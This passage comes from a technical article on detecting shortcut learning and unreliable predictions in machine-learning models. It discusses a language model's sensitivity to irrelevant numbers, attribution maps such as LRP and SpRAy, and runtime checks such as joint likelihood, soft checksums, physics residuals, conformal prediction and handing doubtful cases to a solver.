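They counted a family as sensitive if the natural log of the right answer's probability fell by at least 0.5, which means the probability fell by a factor of about 1.65 or more. They set this threshold before training the probe described below. For the floor-area problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the right answer every time, but the probability it gave that answer fell by a factor of 2.8 between the smallest and largest floor.

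Qwen was sensitive on 70 of 140 labelled families (50.0%), and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 32 (22.9%). Both models were sensitive on only 25 families, so the effect depends on the model as well as the problem. The table shows Qwen's results by type of detail.

| Detail | Example | Labelled families | Sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated quantity | A wall's temperature in a problem about force | 35 | 34.3% |
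| Quantity with the same units as the answer | The torque of a separate machine | 100 | 53.0% |
| Same quantity in other units | 0.2 kW instead of 200 W | 5 | 100% |

Some of the largest drops in the probability of the correct answer occurred when the irrelevant number nearly matched that answer. In one family, the correct torque was 6.928 N·m, and changing the other machine's torque from 3.5 to 6.9 N·m divided that probability by about 23,000. But the probability was only about 2 × 10⁻²⁰ before the change, and Qwen answered all four versions incorrectly, so a large drop can have little practical importance.

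The certificates show that the changes come from the model, not the problem. They don't show that the model uses the detail as a shortcut, because nobody checked whether such details predicted answers in its training data. Taking the largest of three changes also picks up ordinary fluctuations in the model's probabilities. Comparing these drops with the effect of harmless rewording would show how unusual they are.

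Mishra and colleagues then tried to predict sensitivity before the model answers. They recorded Qwen's hidden state, the numbers that layer 18 of 28 computes at the end of the prompt, and averaged it over the four versions. They trained a linear probe on 134 of the 135 families and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this until they had tested every family.

On 70 sensitive and 65 stable families, the probe's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) was 0.760. This means that a randomly chosen sensitive family had a 76% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen stable one. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

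A simpler predictor based on output entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next words, had an AUROC of 0.727. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.074 to 0.141, so the experiment doesn't show that the probe is better. When each method wrongly flagged 10% of the stable families, the probe missed 71.4% of the sensitive ones and entropy missed 64.3%.

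The probe's score may also be too high. It comes from layer 18, the best of all 28 layers, and 71% of the test families had templates similar to ones in training. Mishra and colleagues also tried a group split, holding out whole areas of physics, and the AUROC was 0.750. But a negative control with shuffled labels averaged 0.734, so there is little evidence that the probe works in a new area.

Switching off four of Qwen's attention heads, which pass information between words, gave stronger evidence about the mechanism. It more than cancelled the drop in 20 strongly sensitive families, while random changes of the same size had almost no effect. The same approach had no reliable effect in the other models.

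*Confidence Without Cause* is a preprint, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B are small models from 2024. The percentages shouldn't be taken as estimates for current large models. A 32-billion-parameter model trained for reasoning was sensitive on 27.1% of the families.

### Maps of what a prediction depends on

Most of these tests require someone to suspect a cue or a group. Attribution maps can suggest cues, because they give each part of the input a score for its contribution to a prediction. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) calculates the scores by working backwards from the output, dividing it among the inputs so that

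R₁ + R₂ + … = f(x)

where R₁, R₂ and so on are the scores and f(x) is the output. In a linear model, each score is simply the input times its weight. For the earlier model with weights of 0.1 and 0.3, LRP therefore attributes 90% of each training prediction to the cue, x₂.

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) studied an image classifier that recognised horses well. They used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which maps how much each pixel contributed to a prediction. The maps highlighted a source tag in the lower left corner of about a fifth of the horse pictures. Editing the images confirmed that the classifier relied on this tag. Removing the tag greatly weakened the "horse" prediction, and adding it to a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse".

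People can't inspect thousands of maps one by one, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which calculates a map for every image and groups similar maps for a person to review. For the horse pictures, it found four groups: a horse and rider, a tag on upright pictures, a tag on wide pictures, and surroundings such as wooden hurdles.

SpRAy also found a cue that people had missed when they inspected a neural network's maps by hand. The network needed square pictures, so the software padded the borders. Pictures of aeroplanes mostly got plain blue padding, and the network used the padding to recognise them. Changing it strongly affected the network's output.

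*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) found that SpRAy works poorly when features are complex and when exceptions to the cue are very rare. A handful of unusual pictures may be too few to form a visible group.

### Cues that nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested what happens when users don't know what to look for. They trained classifiers on images with a planted cue: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a model as faulty if adding the cue to other images changed more than 85% of its predictions to the associated class, and as normal if it changed fewer than 10%.

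The maps highlighted the tag when it was in the image. On X-rays used to estimate bone age, the maps' similarity to an ideal map ranged from 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 is identical. But maps from normal models, which didn't rely on the tag, still scored 0.46 to 0.61, so an engineer could wrongly conclude that a normal model relies on it. None of the map methods reliably revealed the blur, even when the researchers knew about it.

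A user who doesn't suspect a cue may inspect only images without it. In the two-weight model, x₂ is 0 when the cue is absent, so its LRP score is 0.3 × 0 = 0. The map then shows no trace of the cue, even though the prediction is wrong because the model relies on it.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). People who hadn't heard about possible cues didn't clearly reject faulty models with any of the three explanation methods. Among people who had heard about them, only those using TCAV clearly rejected faulty models, with a median rating of 2. TCAV measures how strongly a concept chosen by the user, such as stripes, affects the output.

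Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) reply in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that explanations contain more information than people notice. They criticise the similarity scores, which in one comparison of faulty and normal models were 0.991 for ideal maps and 0.996 for pure noise. Instead, they trained 100 faulty and 100 normal models for each cue, then used explanations from 70 of each to train a second classifier to tell the two kinds of model apart.

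On the remaining models, this classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time when given maps, depending on the cue, compared with 50% for guessing. It was right 80% to 89% of the time when given explanations that list influential training examples. When given maps for images from the affected class that didn't contain the cue, it was still right 84% to 90% of the time.

These findings are compatible because Adebayo and colleagues tested people, while Cardozo and colleagues tested a trained classifier. The classifier also learned from 70 models already known to rely on the same cue, which an engineer wouldn't have. The images were simple synthetic shapes, so real photographs may be harder.

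Newer methods are designed to extract more of this information. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) links a prediction to specific regions of specific training images, and reports that this reveals patch cues that ordinary maps miss. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance and uses a statistical test over the whole dataset to compare the rankings of several models.

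Researchers can also check an attribution method before trusting it. *Hide and Seek* (2026) plants a coloured block in a growing share of the training images, which lets a classifier rely less and less on the real content. A good method's scores for the real content should fall as the classifier's accuracy on images without the block falls.

### A test plan for the heated plate

Suppose an engineer has a surrogate for the heated plate that does well on the i.i.d. test. The engineer could test it in this order, from cheapest to most expensive:

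1. Compare its error with that of the average training field, which ignores the conductivities. This field is roughly a straight fall from 1 on the left to 0 on the right. If the true temperatures typically differ from it by 0.1, its relative error is only about 17%, so a surrogate with an error of 10% has learned less than that figure suggests. The engineer should also sort the errors by features such as the contrast between patches.

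2. Multiply each plate's conductivities by 1.1, then by 2 and 10. The temperatures shouldn't change. An error at 1.1 is more worrying, because larger factors soon create a support gap. Flipping the plates upside down would be a weak test, since flipped plates are just as common in the training distribution and a shortcut that works there would still work.

3. Give the surrogate a uniform plate with a conductivity of 1, then reduce the conductivity to 0.1 in a strip along the right edge that takes up a tenth of the width. The temperature at the centre should rise from 0.50 to 1 − 0.5/1.9, or about 0.74. A rule that uses only nearby conductivities would still give 0.50. These plates look unlike the training plates, so a failure suggests a local rule but doesn't prove it.

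4. Train a second network that predicts each temperature only from its position and the conductivities nearby. If it does about as well as the surrogate, the i.i.d. score is no evidence that the surrogate takes the rest of the plate into account. If the dataset includes heat capacities, another network can serve as the negative control.

5. Retrain the surrogate without the tenth of the plates that have the strongest contrast, and test it on those. This takes a full training run but no new simulations.

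6. Run the solver on new pairs of plates that are identical around the centre but differ near the right edge, with both plates drawn from the usual range of patches. If the solver's temperature at the centre changes and the surrogate's doesn't, the surrogate is relying on nearby conductivities as a cue. The engineer should repeat some runs with a different solver and a finer grid, in case the surrogate has learned the original solver's errors.

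## How to flag unreliable predictions in use

The last step of that test plan needs new solver runs, but in everyday use an engineer usually has only a new plate's conductivities and the surrogate's predicted temperatures, and has to decide whether to trust the prediction. Most methods for this calculate a warning score and compare it with a threshold. Ensemble disagreement and hidden-state probes, both covered earlier, can also supply such a score.

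Even a good detector can raise mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 predictions are badly wrong, and a detector flags 95% of these but also 5% of the good ones. It then raises 19 correct alarms and 49 false ones.

### Checking whether the input looks familiar

An input-density detector measures how common an input is in the training data, without looking at the prediction:

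1. Fit a probability model p(x) to the training inputs.
2. Calculate log p(x) for inputs held back from the fit, and choose a threshold that 99% of them exceed.
3. Flag any new input that falls below the threshold.

This needs no solver runs. A simple bell curve takes almost no compute to evaluate, but a large generative model may take longer to run than the surrogate.

Such a detector can catch many support gaps. For example, if a plate conducts ten times better than a typical training plate, the logarithm of its conductivity, averaged over all points, is about 2.3 standard deviations above the training mean. This would be extremely unlikely for a plate drawn from the training distribution.

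But density can also be misleadingly high. If the log-conductivities follow a multidimensional bell curve, the plate with the highest density is a uniform one with a conductivity of 1, because every point has its average value. Its log-density exceeds a typical training plate's by about 512, half the number of grid points. Yet the random process that generated the training plates would almost never produce it. The detector would accept this plate unless the engineer also set an upper threshold.

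A correlation shift is harder to detect because the score depends only on the input. For example, X-rays with the hospital token get the same scores as before even if the token no longer correlates with pneumonia.

For the launcher, the cart with m = 2 and v = 1 is easier to flag because it breaks the pattern v = 2m. A density model would flag it if it modeled mass and speed together, but not if it modeled them separately. If someone adds a heat source to a plate but doesn't record it in the input, no density model of the conductivities can detect the change.

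### Scoring the input and prediction together

Raonić, Mishra and Lanthaler (2025), in *Towards a Certificate of Trust*, score the input and the prediction as a pair. Raonić and colleagues presented the method at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2026. It works as follows:

1. Train a diffusion model on the pairs of inputs and correct outputs that were used to train the surrogate.
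2. For a new input x, let the surrogate make its prediction ŷ.
3. Use the diffusion model to calculate log p(x, ŷ), by following the pair along a path to random noise and adding up how much the space around it stretches or shrinks.
4. Flag the prediction if this value is more than 1.5 standard deviations below the median for a small sample of training cases.

The score has two parts:

log p(x, ŷ) = log p(x) + log p(ŷ | x)

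The joint density has two parts, the input density and a measure of how well the prediction fits the input. A toy problem shows why the second part helps. The inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the correct output is a slow wave for negative inputs and a very fast one for positive inputs. The network learned the slow wave but returned roughly the average for the fast one. Input density is the same on both sides, so it can't be used to distinguish the good predictions from the bad ones. The joint density is concentrated along the slow wave and spread out over the fast one.

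Raonić and colleagues also derive an approximate relation in which a low joint likelihood allows a large error, but they call it a heuristic, and their main evidence is experimental. They counted an error as large if it exceeded the 95th percentile of errors on a sample of training cases. The table's percentages are shares of all test cases.

| Data | What the test cases included | Correctly classified | Large errors accepted | Small errors flagged |
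|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waves | Starting fields outside the training range | 85.5% | 4.0% | 10.5% |
| Fluid flow, trained on one type | Six types of flow | 99.4% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Fluid flow, trained on three types | Six types of flow | 94.7% | 0.9% | 4.4% |
| Humidity, trained on South America | Three other regions | 95.6% | 3.4% | 1.0% |
| Brain tumours | Other scan types, tumours and viewing angles | 74.3% | 7.7% | 18.0% |

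In their plots, errors generally fall as the joint likelihood rises. In three cases from the test with three training flows, the log-likelihoods were 5.51, 5.26 and 4.99, and the errors were 0.020, 0.078 and 0.451. An engineer who has correct answers for about 64 test cases can fit a curve that estimates the error from the likelihood. For the third case, the curve gave an error of 0.578 ± 0.022, which is too high but still a clear warning.

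On the same flows, scores based on the input alone classified 40% to 49% of cases correctly, compared with 94.7% for the joint score. They also accepted large errors in 19% to 35% of all cases.

This comparison is weaker evidence against input-density detectors than it seems. One type of flow, NS-Sines, got the highest input likelihoods despite large errors, but it was part of the training data, and the surrogate needed more examples to predict it well. The likelihoods correctly marked these flows as familiar, so the result mainly shows that familiar inputs can still be difficult. Raonić and colleagues also left NS-Sines out when they set the thresholds. An engineer who didn't know about the large errors might have included it at that step and accepted more bad predictions.

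The method had another weakness on images. When the diffusion model received the classifier's plain labels, pictures of house numbers scored higher than the small photographs used for training, even though the classifier was wrong on every house number. Background pixels and the uniform label channel influenced the score too much. Adding noise to the labels according to the classifier's uncertainty removed this reversal, but the two sets of scores still overlapped substantially.

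The scores also can't rank different surrogates, since one architecture had higher likelihoods than two others but larger errors. The method takes a fair amount of compute because it needs a second trained model and many passes through that model for each prediction.

None of these experiments isolated a correlation shift. The joint score could detect one if the diffusion model gives a low likelihood to a prediction that doesn't fit the rest of the input, as it did for some trucks that the classifier had confidently mislabelled. But the diffusion model learns from the same data as the surrogate, so it may learn the same cue. It would then give a high score to a wrong prediction that follows the old pattern.

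### Soft checksums

Checksums are an old way to detect errors in transmitted data. The sender adds a number calculated from the message, and the receiver repeats the calculation and checks that the numbers match. *Soft Checksums to Flag Untrustworthy Machine Learning Surrogate Predictions* (Lauer, Blake and Freund, 2024) adapts this to neural networks by adding one output and training it to equal a chosen function of the other outputs.

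Suppose a network predicts three temperatures and their sum. For a familiar input, it might return temperatures of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 and a predicted sum of 1.49. The temperatures add up to 1.50, so the mismatch is only 0.01. For an unfamiliar input, it might return 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, which add up to 2.00, and a predicted sum of 1.60. The mismatch is 0.40, which is large enough to flag the prediction as unreliable. Predicting the sum takes almost no extra time or memory.

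Lauer and colleagues tested this on a surrogate for atomic physics calculations in fusion research. The surrogate predicts how strongly a material absorbs radiation at 85 frequencies. They set the threshold so that 99% of validation cases passed, then measured how many out-of-distribution cases also passed.

| Training | Missed with a sum | Missed with a sine of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions and check output only | 8.93% | 3.84% |
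| Also reward mismatches outside the training range | 4.76% | 1.64% |
| Also penalise mismatches on training data | 11.08% | 6.31% |
| Both additions | 13.64% | 7.30% |

These figures are probably optimistic, because Lauer and colleagues chose the settings using the same out-of-distribution data. They also didn't compare soft checksums with other detectors. The reward used random inputs 20% to 25% outside the training range, so it doesn't train the network to detect gaps inside that range.

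The sum has another weakness in the many networks where each output is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer. If the check output's weights equal the sum of the other outputs' weights, the mismatch is zero for every input, however wrong the predictions are. Fitting the last layer perfectly by least squares would produce these weights. The alarm therefore relies on imperfect training, which may be one reason the sine worked better.

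A checksum tests only whether the outputs are consistent with each other. A network that uses a shortcut can compute all its outputs, including the check, from the same cue. When the cue's meaning changes, the outputs can be wrong and still pass the check.

Lauer and colleagues suggest using several check outputs to make a coincidental match less likely. More recently, Lakshmanan and Chopra (2026), in *Hybrid Neural World Models*, apply a similar consistency test without an extra output. They compare two predictions of the same future state and call a solver when the two disagree too much.

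### Checking the prediction against physics

If the outputs must obey a known law, that law can replace the artificial checksum. For the heated plate, an engineer can put the predicted temperatures into the equation, calculate the residual at every grid point, and flag the prediction if the residual is too large. This takes a few arithmetic operations per point and no training. The solver's own solutions may have a nonzero residual on a coarse grid, so the threshold should allow for that.

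A small residual doesn't guarantee a small error, as in the example of the rod with the wrong end temperature. A large residual can also come from a tiny error. If a plate has a conductivity of 1 everywhere and a prediction is off by 0.1 sin(πx), which is 0.1 in the middle, the residual is at most about 1. If the prediction is instead off by 0.001 at a single point, the residual there is about 4, because it is calculated from differences between neighbouring points, divided by the square of their small spacing. Averaging the residual over small areas reduces this problem but can hide narrow errors.

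Checking a conserved total is simpler but rules out fewer mistakes. Lakshmanan and Chopra tested two such checks on a ball bouncing inside a box, comparing the predicted energy and momentum with their starting values. The energy check had an average AUROC of 0.80 over six time intervals. The momentum check averaged 0.50, no better than guessing, because hitting a wall reverses part of the ball's momentum even when the prediction is perfect. A conservation check therefore has to account for everything that can change the total.

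Physics checks can catch correlation shifts because they don't depend on patterns in the training data. But their equations must describe the current system. If someone adds a heat source to the plate, a surrogate that follows the old rule may still satisfy the old equation exactly. The residual reveals the error only if the engineer includes the new source in the equation.

Residual checks are unavailable when nobody knows the governing law, as with some experimental data, or when the model doesn't predict every quantity in the equation. A binding model that returns only an affinity, for example, provides no field to put into an equation. The checks are also unavailable when a surrogate jumps so far ahead in time that its output can't be used to estimate rates of change.

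### Error bands from past errors

Conformal prediction turns a model's past errors into an error band. It needs calibration cases, which have known answers and weren't used in training. Suppose a surrogate's errors at the centre of nine plates, in order of size, are

0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.09

For an 80% band, take the eighth smallest error, 0.05. If the surrogate predicts 0.62 for a new plate, the band runs from 0.57 to 0.67. In general, with n calibration cases and an allowed failure rate of α, the method takes the error with rank

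k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

Here that is 10 × 0.8 = 8. The new plate's error is equally likely to have any of the ten ranks among the ten plates, so it has an 80% chance of ranking in the first eight and falling within the band. A 95% band would require a tenth calibration error, but there are only nine, so the method has to return an infinitely wide band. Once the calibration errors are available, the method adds negligible computation to each prediction.

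The argument works for any model, but it requires the new case to be exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that every order of the ten plates is equally likely. New plates from the same distribution meet this condition. If the new plates have a much finer grain and their errors are always above 0.1, the 80% band never contains the true temperature.

When the condition holds, the method works well. *Conformal Prediction for Neural Operators* (2026) reports that 90% bands contained the correct value 89.11% of the time with 200 calibration cases. The 90% guarantee applies to each point separately, so on a plate with 1,024 points, about 100 true temperatures would still be outside their bands on average.

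*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tested 12 methods of estimating uncertainty on seven engineering datasets. On ordinary test data, conformal 95% bands contained at least 94.6% of the true values in every dataset. On harder cases, such as concrete older than any specimen in the training data, average coverage fell to between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always return a finite band. Gaussian processes sometimes reached full coverage, but only with bands twice as wide as the whole range of the target.

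A good average can hide these failures. *Conformally Calibrated Adaptive Computation in Neural Operators* (2026) mixed familiar fluid problems with severely shifted ones. When 10% of the cases were shifted, coverage was 90% because nearly all the familiar cases passed, even though the shifted ones failed. In flow through porous material, the system sent every shifted input to its largest network, but coverage still collapsed. The shifted materials varied so much from point to point that a simple input check would have flagged them all.

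Chaining surrogates can break exchangeability even when the original inputs are familiar. *Physics-Informed Conformal Prediction* (2026) explains that the second surrogate receives the first one's predictions but was calibrated on correct inputs. The second surrogate's bands therefore aren't guaranteed to keep their stated coverage.

The size of a distribution shift may not be the best guide to how much it harms predictions. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a study of data from the COVID-19 period, links failures to how concentrated a model's dependence is. This would make sense if the models relied on a few cues whose meaning changed, but the link doesn't prove that they did.

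### What reweighting needs

Weighted conformal prediction can correct for some shifts by giving more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new ones. The weight of a case with input x is

w(x) = density of x in use / density of x in calibration

Suppose the first six of the nine calibration plates are smooth and the last three are rough. In use, two thirds of the plates are rough instead of one third. Each rough plate then gets a weight of 2 and each smooth plate a weight of 0.5, for a total of 9. A new rough plate adds a weight of 2, bringing the total to 11. The 80% band has to cover 80% of this total, or 8.8. Errors up to 0.05 account for a weight of only 7, so the band widens from 0.05 to 0.09.

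This method has three requirements. The engineer needs inputs from actual use to estimate the weights. The calibration cases must include all the kinds of input that occur in use. And the relation between inputs and results must stay the same, because reweighting can't correct a change in it.

If 95% of the plates in use were rough, the three rough calibration plates wouldn't provide enough evidence for a finite 80% band, so the method would return an infinitely wide one, which amounts to abstaining. Lawal and colleagues found that it abstained on 85% of cases under their hardest shifts, and on 98% where the test range didn't overlap with the training range. Using the exact weights didn't make it abstain less. On the concrete data, its 95% bands covered only 67% of the few cases it answered.

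Abstaining is often the right response, but then the engineer needs another way to get an answer.

### Handing doubtful cases to a solver

One option is to run the reference solver on doubtful cases and keep the surrogate for the rest. In May 2026, Lakshmanan and Chopra tested this on three systems: a chemical reaction with moving fronts, a gas with shock waves, and the bouncing ball. Their surrogates can jump ahead by different amounts of time. The method makes one jump of length T, then starts again and makes two jumps of length T/2. The warning score is the difference,

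score = ‖f(s, T) − f(f(s, T/2), T/2)‖

where s is the current state and f the surrogate. An exact solution gives the same result both ways. The surrogate must train on several jump lengths, but the score needs no governing equation and only two extra passes through the network.

Agreement alone doesn't mean the predictions are right. When Lakshmanan and Chopra trained networks only to make the two results agree, the networks learned to return their input unchanged, which made the score nearly zero without predicting any motion. Lakshmanan and Chopra therefore trained the final surrogates on correct solver results.

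By default, the researchers set the threshold so that a quarter of validation cases would go to the solver. On ordinary test cases with jumps of 64 steps, this reduced the average error by 43% to 52%, and the combined system was still about three times as fast as the solver. Sending a random quarter of cases to the solver would reduce the error by 25%, because the study treats the solver's results as exact.

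The threshold controls the trade-off between error and speed. If d is the share of cases sent to the solver and the surrogate is S times as fast, the combined system's speed-up is approximately

1 / (d + 3/S)

because every case needs three passes through the surrogate. On the same processor, S was 72 for the reaction and 26 for the gas. The last column of the table uses this formula, and the error reductions are ranges over ordinary and shifted test sets.

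| Sent to solver | Error reduction, random choice | Error reduction, reaction | Error reduction, gas | Estimated speed-up, reaction / gas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 20–26% | 33–40% | 7.1 / 4.6 |
| 25% | 25% | 46–53% | 52–63% | 3.4 / 2.7 |
| 50% | 50% | 75–87% | 73–86% | 1.8 / 1.6 |

Sending even a tenth of cases to the solver removes most of the surrogate's speed advantage. Because the thresholds are set on validation data, the system may send more cases to the solver than planned when the test data has shifted. That would make it slower, and part of the lower error would come from the extra solver runs.

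With one training run per system, the score had an average AUROC of 0.82 on ordinary test cases, compared with 0.77 for an ensemble of three networks. When averaged over three runs, which the study reports separately, the score's AUROC was also 0.77. But the method still needs only one trained network.

Its clearest failure was on the bouncing ball when gravity and the bounciness of the walls changed. In the first set of runs, the AUROC fell to 0.44 for jumps of 16 steps, which is worse than guessing. Lakshmanan and Chopra attribute this to miscounted collisions. This is also largely a correlation shift, because gravity and bounciness aren't inputs to the network, so the same starting state can lead to a different result.

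A falling ball shows why the score can miss such a change. Suppose a surrogate has learned that gravity is 9.8 m/s². It predicts that a ball released from rest falls 0.196 m in 0.2 seconds, whether the surrogate covers that time in one jump or two. If gravity is now 12 m/s², the ball actually falls 0.240 m. The warning score is zero because the two predictions agree, but both are off by 0.044 m.

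A hidden change can sometimes be detected, though. The shifted reaction tests also changed constants that the network doesn't receive, and the AUROC averaged over three runs stayed between 0.63 and 0.73. The starting patterns may have looked different enough to affect the predictions.

The table compares the methods on the two kinds of shift. "Measured" marks an experimental result, and "reasoned" marks a conclusion drawn from how the method works.

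| Method | Support gap | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|
| Input density | Can catch it, but may accept unusual inputs with high density (reasoned) | Misses it if the inputs look the same (reasoned) |
| Joint likelihood | Flagged most humidity forecasts for other regions (measured) | May miss it if the diffusion model learned the same cue (reasoned) |
| Soft checksum | Missed 1.6–13.6% of cases, with settings tuned on them (measured) | Likely to miss it if all outputs use the same cue (reasoned) |
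| Physics check | Catches predictions that break the law (reasoned) | Can catch it if the check uses the current physics (reasoned) |
| Conformal band | Coverage collapsed on shifted porous materials (measured) | No guarantee (reasoned) |
| Weighted conformal band | Abstained on 98% of cases without overlap (measured) | Can't correct for it (reasoned) |
| One jump against two | AUROC 0.71–1.00 for jumps longer than in training (measured) | AUROC 0.43–0.77 for the ball under the largest changes, averaged over three runs (measured) |
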